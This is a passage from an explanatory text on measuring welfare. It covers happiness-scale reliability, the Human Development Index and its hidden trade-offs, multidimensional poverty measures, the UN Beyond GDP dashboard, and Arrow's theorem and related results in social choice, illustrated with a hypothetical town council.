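| Choice | Respondents | Answers matched | Expected more from the first, chose the second | Expected more from the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | telephone sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
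| Sleep or income | students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| An interesting career or a practical one | students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The choice of fruit served to check the method, because little besides enjoyment was at stake. In the other rows, most of the mismatches run in one direction. In all seven scenarios in which one option offered more money, respondents favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Mistaken forecasts can't explain this, because many people who chose the money had predicted that it would make them less happy. The effects they expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, although their own expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. Of the questions the Denver patients were asked, the one on life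 satisfaction matched their choices most closely.

These were hypothetical choices and predicted feelings, so real decisions may differ. A desire theorist can still conclude that satisfaction surveys miss some of what people want. A hedonist can answer that people knowingly give up some of their own good for their families or careers. The result also affects estimates of what relief from back pain is worth. If surveys understate how much money matters to people and its true weight is 0.2 points per 1,000 dollars, relief is worth 3,000 dollars a year to them instead of 6,000.

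### Can relabelling the scale reverse the averages?

Suppose everyone on the north side of a town calls themselves "pretty happy", while on the south side 60% say they are "very happy" and 40% "not too happy". If a researcher codes "very happy" as 2, "pretty happy" as 1 and "not too happy" as 0, the north's average is 1 and the south's is 1.2. But the answers don't show that "pretty happy" lies exactly halfway between the other two. If the researcher codes it as 1.5 instead, the north's average rises to 1.5 while the south's stays at 1.2. Which side is happier on average therefore depends on the coding, even though both codings keep the answers in the same order.

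Many economists try to avoid this problem by treating the answers as rough reports of an underlying, continuous level of happiness, which they usually assume is normally distributed in each group. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that this does not solve the problem unless happiness is equally spread out in both groups. Suppose happiness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the north, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the south. Replacing each person's level X with e^X keeps everybody in the same order but widens the gaps between the happiest people. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is about 4.5 for the north and 6.9 for the south, so the south now has the higher average. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a transformation that stretches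 the bottom of the scale can reverse the order.

If researchers assume that happiness is normally distributed within each group, happier answers can lower a group's estimated average. In an example from a 2014 draft by Bond and Lang, 55 percent of each of two groups are "not too happy", while 20 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second are "very happy". The first group's answers are happier, but its estimated average is lower, at −0.18 against −0.14. Its additional "very happy" answers imply a wider spread, which also lowers the estimated happiness of its "not too happy" majority.

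Bond and Lang applied their test to nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. They allow that researchers can still learn from happiness surveys, but researchers would have to agree on which distributions are plausible. For example, someone who believes that happiness is strongly skewed, with a long tail of very unhappy people, can conclude from the American data they examine that economic growth raised average happiness.

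Defenders of the surveys reply that not all codings are equally believable. According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), the useful question is how close the scales come to having equal steps, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give a test for whether any relabelling can reverse a result. If one group has a larger share of people than another above every dividing line on the scale, no relabelling can put the other group ahead. The comparison between the town's north and south fails this test, because the north has more people above "not too happy" and the south has more above "pretty happy".

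Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) also estimates how unequal the steps are. In an experiment added in 2026, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain placed sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the points of a life-satisfaction scale to be. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single jump) by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points by the largest standard deviation possible. Among those who passed the checks, the average score was about 0.17 after corrections for low effort. Around 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be equal.

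In the town, coding "pretty happy" as 1.5 gives a score of 0.5, and almost none of the participants in the experiment scored higher than that. But the averages for north and south switch order once the code rises above 1.2, a score of only 0.2. That is close enough to the participants' average score to make the comparison between north and south doubtful, although the experiment used an 11-point scale and the town's scale has only three points.

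Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers. Relabelling can reverse the direction of about 60 percent of them, but only about 25 percent if the relabelling's score is limited to 0.2. Within that limit, relabelling reversed almost none of the estimates that supported the papers' conclusions and were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Comparisons of size were much less reliable. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment could change substantially. The claim that back pain makes people less satisfied is therefore more reliable than the figure of 6,000 dollars.

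A sceptic can object that the slider task assumes people know how far apart two levels of satisfaction are, which is part of the dispute. Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then state their actual height. Comparing the two answers gave scores of about 0.14. This avoids the objection, but only by assuming that people use a satisfaction scale the same way they use a height scale.

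### Differences in how people use a scale

Even if everyone treated the steps as equal, one person's 7 could be another's 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for such differences using questions that should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they had about 3,350 online workers rate the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. Some people gave higher numbers than others throughout, and some used more of the scale. People who gave high ratings to circles and other test items also tended to report higher well-being, which suggests that part of the variation in reported well-being comes from how people use the scale.

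Correcting for these habits barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. It mattered most for estimates of inequality, where the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half once the researchers removed random error and differences in scale use. A council that relied on the raw answers would greatly overestimate how unequal its residents' well-being is. The sample did not represent the general population, and the researchers could not use ratings of circles to detect habits that affect only questions about satisfaction.

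Some people use only a few points of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this, and that it biases estimates of how education and income affect well-being. This bias helps explain why education often seems to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers account for income. If the town doesn't correct for it, it might underestimate how much the school would benefit its pupils.

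People can also change how they use the scale. Someone who loses the use of her legs and later reports as much satisfaction as before may have built a life she likes equally well, or she may have lowered her standard for a 7. Her score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What choices and reports can establish

If Vera understands what she is paying for and keeps paying for the bus even when the default option changes, the council has good evidence that she prefers it to the other things she could have bought. Her choice is weak evidence of how she would value a clinic she has never been able to use. It also doesn't show whether she gains more from the bus than somebody else would gain from treatment, even if she would pay a high price, because what she would pay depends on how much money she has.

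Surveys can cover goods that people cannot buy, and large surveys can show fairly reliably whether a change is associated with more or less satisfaction. They are weaker evidence of how much one good is worth relative to another, or of how much two people differ in satisfaction. Residents may also distort their answers somewhat if they expect the council to act on them.

When residents' choices and reports point to the same option, forecasting errors and odd uses of the rating scale are less likely to explain the result, though choices and reports can both still reflect low expectations. When they point to different options, the council needs to find out why. If residents misjudged how a long commute would feel, better information might change their choices. If they accepted the commute for their children's sake, a survey of their own satisfaction leaves out what they were trying to achieve.

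## Welfare with several dimensions

Even if the council trusted all its figures about residents, they would measure different things, such as years of life, years of schooling, dollars, burglaries and hours spent with friends. Suppose people on the north side of town live to 75 on average and have 8 years of schooling, while people on the south side live to 73 and have 11 years. Adding the years gives the north 83 and the south 84. If the council counts life expectancy in months instead, the north has 908 and the south 887, although nobody's life has changed. The choice of units determines how much schooling counts as much as a year of life, which is one year in the first sum and 12 years in the second.

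A single exchange rate would not suit everyone either. An extra $1,000 a year does more for a poor family than for a rich one, and extra years of life may be worth less to someone who would spend most of them lonely or afraid.

There are three main ways to handle several dimensions of welfare. A composite index merges indicators into one number using fixed weights and a formula. A dashboard shows the indicators separately. A partial ranking places one state above another only if it is no worse on any dimension and better on at least one.

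### The capability approach

For hedonists, pleasure is a common measure of all these goods. The best-known argument for keeping the dimensions apart is the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, and taking part in the life of the community. A person's capability is the range of functionings she could achieve if she chose to. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as undernourished as someone who has no food, but the person fasting could choose to eat.

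Income is a poor guide to capability. A wheelchair user may have the same income as her neighbour but be unable to reach a shop that her neighbour can walk to. More money would help her only if she could spend it on a ramp or a suitable bus.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of each, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortfall in another. Higher wages, for example, would not compensate women for losing the vote. Sen has declined to fix a list. He thinks people should choose the capabilities and their weights through public discussion, and that the choice can depend on what the list is for.

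Thresholds give little guidance to a town that cannot afford to bring everyone up to all of them. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, because some people will go without something they are entitled to whatever the town does. Even if she is right, the town still has to decide how to spend its money. Capabilities are also hard to observe, since it is easier to record that somebody never travels than to find out whether she could. Most indices inspired by the approach therefore use people's achievements, such as years of schooling, as proxies for what they are able to do.

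### Ranking without weights

A partial ranking needs no exchange rates between dimensions. It works like the Pareto principle, with dimensions in place of people, and economists say the better option dominates the other. The table shows four countries from the *Human Development Report 2025* by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) combines the other four columns.

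| Country | HDI | Life expectancy | Expected years of schooling | Average years of schooling among adults | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.858 | 80.0 | 13.4 | 11.9 | $36,096 |
| Panama | 0.839 | 79.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | $34,385 |
| Brunei | 0.837 | 75.3 | 13.7 | 9.3 | $75,827 |
| Costa Rica | 0.833 | 80.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 | $23,417 |

Oman is ahead of Panama on all four indicators, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Brunei and Costa Rica have almost the same HDI, but people in Brunei have more than three times the income and people in Costa Rica live five and a half years longer, so which country ranks higher depends on the weights.

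Dominance is rare among countries at a similar level. The 13 countries from Oman (50th) to Costa Rica (62nd) in UNDP's ranking form 78 pairs, and the only case of dominance is that Oman dominates Panama. Countries that are further apart are easier to rank. For example, all 13 dominate Benin, where life expectancy is 60.8 years and income per person is $3,806.

Adding dimensions makes dominance even rarer. If performance on each dimension were independent of the others, the chance that one of two countries dominates the other would be 1 in 2^(d−1) for d dimensions, which is 1 in 8 for four dimensions and about 1 in a billion for 31. Real indicators tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more likely, but a long list will still leave most pairs of similar countries unranked.

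Sen proposes ranking one country above another when it comes out ahead under every reasonable set of weights. For example, people who disagree about exactly how much health matters may all give it between 30 and 50 percent of the total weight, and one country may come out ahead throughout that range. This method ranks more pairs than dominance does. It leaves a pair unranked when the result depends on which reasonable weights are used, but the two countries may still be comparable if people just haven't settled the weights.

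### How the Human Development Index works

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the HDI in 1990 as a rival to national income. Sen, who helped to design it, at first thought a single number was too crude. Haq persuaded him that only an equally crude number would draw attention away from national income.

The calculation in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using a minimum and a maximum called goalposts.

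| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling for children | 0 | 18 |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 |
| Income per person (2021 prices, adjusted for purchasing power) | $100 | $75,000 |

The health index is (L − 20)/(85 − 20), where L is life expectancy. The education index is the average of the two schooling figures after the same conversion. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar expands people's capabilities less the more money they already have. The income index is ln(Y/100)/ln(750), where Y is income. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which is the cube root of their product. Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, so its HDI is 0.515.

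Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the ordinary average of its three component indices. It now uses the geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven results. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.62, while a country with 0.7 on all three gets 0.7 either way.

Small changes in the weights can reverse close rankings. Brunei is just ahead of Costa Rica when the three dimensions count equally. If health had 40 percent of the weight and education and income 30 percent each, Costa Rica would lead by about 0.841 to 0.839. The ranking matters to Brunei's government. According to Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, the government aims to be among the world's top ten nations by 2035 and measures quality of life with reference to the HDI. Brunei can raise its HDI only through longer lives and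 more schooling, because its income per person is already above $75,000, the level beyond which more income adds nothing to the index.

### The price of a year of life

The formula contains an exchange rate between income and length of life, though UNDP never chose one directly. If schooling stays the same, the HDI stays the same as long as (L − 20) × ln(Y/100) does. A small increase in life expectancy raises this product by ln(Y/100) per year of life. A small increase in income raises it by (L − 20)/Y per dollar. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the amount of income that counts the same as one more year of life:

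Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Income equal to one more year of life | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $58 | 5.8% |
| $3,806 (Benin) | 60.8 | $340 | 8.9% |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,180 | 10.4% |

Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, criticised these hidden exchange rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). Using the goalposts of the time, he found that a year of life counted for about 50 cents of income in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in Qatar. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was barely above the minimum goalpost, where the logarithm is close to zero. He warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still see its HDI rise if its economy grew a little. The current goalposts make the values less extreme, but the warning still holds. If a country with an income of $1,000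 and a life expectancy of 60 lost a year of life expectancy, two years of 3 percent growth would be enough to restore its HDI.

Ravallion also thought the index valued schooling far too highly. Today, one more year of schooling for the average adult raises Benin's HDI as much as about $1,170 of extra income per person, a 31 percent increase. Typical estimates are that a year of schooling raises earnings by around 10 percent. Benin's HDI would also not fall if the country gained that year of schooling but lost three years of life expectancy.

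Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 revision, replied that the HDI measures capabilities and does not put a price on lives. They argued that a year of life counts for few dollars in a poor country because each dollar helps people so much there. The declining value of money explains part of the pattern. With the logarithm of income and an ordinary average, a year of life would be worth about 10 percent of income everywhere, or $102 at an income of $1,000 and $5,090 at $50,000. The geometric mean cuts the poor country's figure from $102 to $58, which the declining value of money does not explain. To justify that cut, defenders need a further reason, such as that countries should first improve whatever they are worst at. Here the poor country's income index is 0.35 and its health index is 0.62, so the formula gives more weight to income.

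The figure of $58 is also less shocking than it sounds, because it refers to income per year. Someone who received an extra $58 every year for 60 years would get about $3,450, nearly three and a half times her annual income. That isn't an absurd value for a year of life, though it might still be too low.

The minimum life expectancy of 20 years is harder to defend. UNDP justifies it by pointing out that no country in the 20th century had a lower figure. But a minimum of 40 would raise the value of a year of life in the poor country from $58 to $115, and historical records cannot show which value is better.

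Ravallion wanted UNDP to use a different formula and make its exchange rates explicit. UNDP could do both and still publish a single number, which has practical uses. Zoundi notes that Brazil adapted the index to its municipalities, which helped local governments target social policies. A single number can also draw attention to a problem. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The slowdown was not visible in world economic growth, which continued at its usual rate of about 2.3 percent, as Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) reported. However, readers would have to look at the index's components to learn what had gone wrong. For example, expected years of schooling fell in nearly a third of countries.

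A single number can hide large differences between countries. On UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index, countries with low HDIs average 0.62 and those with very high HDIs average 0.61. Yet according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026), people in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and their economies do less damage to it, while richer countries offer more public open space in cities and protect habitats better.

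### Deprivations that overlap

The HDI uses national averages, so it would not change if one half of a country had all the schooling and income. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers the index for each dimension according to how unequally that dimension is distributed. This reduces Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. But the adjusted version measures inequality in each dimension separately, so it cannot show whether the people with the shortest lives are also the poorest and least educated.

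In 2011, Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a method that can detect overlaps of this kind. An analyst first sets a minimum for each indicator and records which people fall below it. She then gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of each person's deprivations. Anyone whose total reaches a chosen cutoff counts as poor. The poverty measure is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of deprivations they suffer. If 40 percent of people are poor and have half of the possible deprivations on average, the measure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Unlike a simple count of the poor, it rises when a poor person becomes deprived in another indicator.

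Two hypothetical villages, Upton and Netherby, have three families each, and poverty is measured in three equally weighted dimensions: health, education and living standards. In Upton, each family falls short in a different dimension. In Netherby, one family falls short in all three and the others in none. A dashboard would show a third of families falling short in each dimension in both villages. How much the Alkire-Foster measure reflects this difference in overlap depends on its cutoff, the number of dimensions in which a family must fall short to count as poor. With a cutoff of two, the measure is 0 for Upton and 1/3 for Netherby. With a cutoff of one, it is 1/3 for both, because all three families in Upton then count as poor, each with a third of the possible deprivations.

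UNDP and Alkire's research group at Oxford use the method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators, including nutrition, school attendance, sanitation and cooking fuel. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, and a household counts as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least a third. Down To Earth reports about 1.2 billion poor people across 108 countries in the 2026 figures, the first increase since measurement began in 2010.

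Ravallion objected to these weights too. A child's death has a weight of 1/6, the same as three of the six living-standards indicators together, such as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning few household goods. He preferred to report each kind of deprivation separately. Alkire, Foster and Maria Emma Santos answered that separate figures don't show who is poor in several ways at once. The case of Upton and Netherby supports them on this point, but it doesn't justify any particular weights. An analyst could publish how many households have one, two or three deprivations, which would show the overlap and require fewer judgements about how bad each deprivation is.

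### Where the dimensions disagree

Health, schooling and income often improve together, so the choice of weights matters less. Other parts of a good life do not follow them as closely. The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. Its first results, published in 2025, cover about 203,000 people in nationally representative samples from 22 countries and territories. Participants answer two questions in each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security.

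Indonesia had the highest average across these areas and Japan the lowest, but the UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) ranks Japan far above Indonesia. Richer countries generally did better on financial security and on people's overall evaluation of their lives, but several did worse than poorer countries on meaning and relationships. Some of these results may reflect differences in how people across countries use rating scales. The results also reflect the choice of dimensions. Money has a sixth of the weight in the study's average and a third in the HDI, which excludes relationships and meaning.

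### The United Nations dashboard

In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, led by Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to propose indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. *Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of this High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts.

| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
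|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | deaths in armed conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, air quality |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | income inequality, women's pay relative to men's, multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

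Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members already monitor. The experts want separate indicators for the environment partly because a measure of total wealth could rise while forests and soils decline, if a country built enough roads and machines. They also say that no metric can adequately capture violations such as torture.

The expert group recognises a serious drawback of a dashboard, which is that it cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. The group therefore recommends developing a few headline numbers, but warns that there is no universally accepted way to combine the dimensions and that different assumptions can lead to very different results. It calls equal weights like those of the HDI transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

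The experts did not agree on a headline number, but they describe two options. One is household income per person, raised in countries with less inequality than a fixed reference level and lowered in those with more. The data for this measure are widely available, but it leaves out health and everything else besides income. The other option starts from the same figure and subtracts something for each dimension, such as health or air quality, in which a country falls below a benchmark such as the median. As described, it would not count improvements above the benchmark. The weights, which set how much one good is worth compared with another, would come from people's own preferences. Researchers could estimate these preferences from people's choices or from life-satisfaction surveys, but the surveys are least reliable for such comparisons.

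Governments have not agreed on how many headline numbers to use either. The United Nations (2026) reports that more than 160 submissions, summarised in a September paper, were divided between no headline number, a few, and a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, beginning with consultations and leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already use dashboards. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain tracks 59 indicators of its own.

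### Whether a dashboard avoids weighting

Dashboards involve some arbitrary weighting even before anyone uses them to make a decision, although their supporters sometimes say they avoid it. An indicator left off the dashboard gets no weight, and a dimension with three indicators will probably get more attention than a dimension with one. Readers who count how many indicators went up and how many went down are giving them all equal weight.

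A town council that sets a budget still has to weigh these dimensions against each other. Suppose it can fund either a clinic that would add a total of 20 years of life among residents or a school that would provide 300 years of schooling. If the council picks the clinic, it acts as if a year of life were worth at least 15 years of schooling. The next year, it can afford either safer road crossings, which would add 30 years of life, or evening classes, which would provide 300 years of schooling. If it picks the classes, it acts as if a year of life were worth at most 10 years of schooling.

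Over the two years, the town gains 20 years of life and 300 years of schooling. If it had built the school and then the crossings, it would have gained 30 years of life and the same 300 years of schooling. The council's result is worse on one dimension and better on none because its two decisions used incompatible weights. Opening the clinic could hardly have made life less urgent by enough to justify the change in weights, since it added only 20 years of life among 900 people.

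The council can avoid this mistake without a precise exchange rate. For the first decision, it only has to judge whether a year of life is worth more or less than 15 years of schooling. Residents who think it is worth 20, 40 or 100 years can all support the clinic. A composite index needs exact weights because it has to rank every possible combination, whereas a council has to rank only the projects it can afford. The council can also choose weights that fit its own circumstances, and residents can vote it out if they disagree. They need to know the weights to do that, so the council should publish the figure of 15 with its decision.

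## Combining the judgements of many people into one

The council could let residents vote instead of setting the weights itself. In the town example, the clinic beats the school by 600 votes to 300, because groups A and C both rank it higher. The school beats the bus line by the same margin, with the votes of A and B. The clinic nevertheless loses to the bus line by 600 to 300, because B and C prefer the bus line.

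The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such majority cycles in 1785. The majority's ranking is inconsistent even though each resident's is consistent. Whichever project the town builds, 600 residents would have preferred one particular alternative. The result also depends on the order of the votes. If the town first chooses between the clinic and the school and then puts the winner against the bus line, the bus line wins. If it starts with the school and the bus line, the clinic wins. A chair who knows the rankings can get any project chosen by saving it for the last vote. Calling the three projects equally good would disregard a two-to-one majority on every pair.

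### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He listed conditions that a good voting rule should meet and worked out which rules meet them, instead of examining rules one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow regarded these conditions as value judgements, not as self-evident truths.

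In his notation, x Rᵢ y means that person i ranks option x at least as high as option y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i ranks x strictly higher. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings. A social welfare function f turns each profile into a relation R for the group, and x P y means that x R y holds but y R x does not.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result whatever rankings people have | f is defined for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) |
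| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | For all x, y and z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | There is no person d such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x P_d y implies x P y |
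| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on {x, y} for every i, then R and R* agree on {x, y} |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs fails only social ordering.

The proof uses decisive sets. A set of people is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group's preference is the same. By weak Pareto, all 900 residents together are decisive. The main step is to show that any decisive set with at least two members contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive resident, who is a dictator.

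Suppose that A and B together are decisive, and that residents have the rankings in the town example. A and B both rank the school above the bus line, so the town does too. If the town also ranks the clinic above the bus line, A has got its way on that pair against everyone else. If it does not, the town ranks the bus line at least level with the clinic, so it must rank the school above the clinic. Only B ranks the school above the clinic, so B has got its way on that pair against everyone else.

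If a set of residents prevails on one pair of options against everyone else, it also prevails on every other pair. Suppose the town ranks the clinic above the bus line whenever everyone in set A does and everyone else ranks them the other way. Let A rank the clinic first, the bus line second and the school third, and let everyone else put the bus line first. The town ranks the clinic above the bus line because A does, and the bus line above the school because everybody does, so it must rank the clinic above the school. This holds however people outside A rank the clinic and the school against each other, so by independence A always prevails on that pair. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

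### What each way out gives up

Majority voting works if people's rankings are similar enough. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters never produces a majority cycle if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie on either side of that person's favourite. Suppose the town has chosen the bus line and must decide whether to run few, some or many buses. A wants many, then some, then few. B has the opposite ranking, and C wants some, then many, then few. "Some" beats each of the others by 600 to 300. With single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite always wins.

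Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that rankings like those in the original town example are not single-peaked, however the options are arranged. With three options on a line, a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last, but each of the town's projects comes last for one group. Relying on single-peakedness means giving up unrestricted domain. This is a small loss when the options differ mainly in one respect, such as price, but single-peakedness doesn't help the town choose between a clinic, a school and a bus line.

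Another option is to give up independence, as the Borda count does. Each resident gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. In the town, each project gets 1,800 points. If the residents of B hear that the buses will be noisy and move the bus line from second place to last, the clinic rises to 2,100 points and the school stays at 1,800. The clinic now beats the school, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

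The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for the options that independence excludes. In the American presidential election of 2000, whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not have depended on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it is less clear that their opinion of him should have been irrelevant. A resident who ranks the bus line between the school and the clinic may also care more about the difference between those two than a resident who ranks it last. But the bus line's placement is weak evidence of this, because anyone can create such gaps by adding options to the list. The Borda count also gives voters a reason to misstate their rankings.

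The town could instead give up the demand for a complete ranking. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to have consistent preferences the way a person does. Arrow replied that without them, a group's choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options, as it does when the town's chair picks the order of the votes. Charles Plott later showed that requiring only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, and not its ties, is enough to prevent this. The clinic could then tie with the school, and the school with the bus line, even if the clinic ranked above the bus line.

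In 1969, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of people who can decide any question if they agree and who each have a veto if they don't. Recording the ties as unranked pairs would leave the vetoes in place. The most equal version gives every resident a veto, so the town ranks one project above another only when all 900 residents do, which never happens in the town example.

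### Sen's diagnosis

Arrow excluded information about how strong people's preferences are, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by giving each person a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. He could then ask which kinds of information are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

Sen proved that the impossibility remains even with cardinal information, as long as utilities are not comparable between people. If we cannot compare one person's units with another's, the group ranking must stay the same when we multiply one person's numbers by ten. The total gains in the opening example favoured the school, but multiplying A's gains by ten would put the clinic first. Once utilities are comparable, several rules become available, including adding them up and giving priority to the worst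 off.

Rankings also leave out who is rich and who is poor. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the town could move some money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were the rich one, so a rule that used only those preferences would have to treat the two cases alike. Arrow's conditions allow a rule to consider who is rich or poor, but the theorem shows that the conditions still conflict when it does.

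A smaller addition is to ask voters for grades. Suppose the town ranks projects by their median grade. Group A grades the clinic excellent, the school good and the bus line poor. B grades the school excellent, the bus line acceptable and the clinic poor. C grades the bus line excellent, the clinic acceptable and the school poor. The school wins with a median of "good", while the others get "acceptable". With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar impossibility result holds if people have very different standards for awarding a grade. Life-satisfaction surveys face the same problem when two equally satisfied people give different answers, such as 7 and 8.

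### The discursive dilemma

The difficulty arises with judgements as well as preferences. Three councillors must decide whether to build the bus line, and they agree that the town should build it if and only if it is affordable and people will use it.

| | The bus is affordable | People will use it | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | yes | yes | yes |
| Second councillor | yes | no | no |
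| Third councillor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed this pattern in 1986 in relation to courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it, and it became known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that, for logically connected questions like these, no rule for combining judgements can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all people alike and all propositions alike, and always give the group complete and consistent judgements.

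The council could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them. It would then build the bus line, which two of its three members oppose. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and reject the bus line, but it would have no shared reason to give residents, because the members who voted no disagree about what is wrong with the plan.

A similar problem can arise for one person who judges options by several criteria. Suppose Vera ranks one project above another whenever it is better on at least two of three criteria. If the three criteria produce the same rankings as the three groups, her preferences will form a cycle. In 1954 Kenneth May used this analogy to explain why people in experiments often had cyclical preferences. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values in this way. A person could have ranked the same options differently,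 but a moral value allows only one ranking of them, so a rule for weighing values doesn't need to handle every possible profile.

### The jury theorem

Whether people will use the bus is a question of fact, and Condorcet's jury theorem provides a mathematical argument for trusting a majority on such questions. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

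Suppose three councillors vote independently and each is right 70 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With 11 councillors, the figure is about 92 percent. But if each councillor is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

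Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of combining judgements. Suppose everyone relies on the same passenger forecast half the time and judges independently the other half. If the forecast is right 70 percent of the time, each person is still right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority vote among three people is right only 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 74.2 percent of the time, and even a vote among a million is right at most 85 percent of the time, because more voters can't correct an error they all share. A council that wants an accurate answer may gain more from a second, independent forecast than from more votes based on the first.

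The same arithmetic bears on the discursive dilemma. Suppose each councillor has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent. The council then reaches the correct decision about the bus line this often:

| | Voting on the premises | Voting only on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The bus is affordable and people will use it | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of these is true | 83% | 89% |
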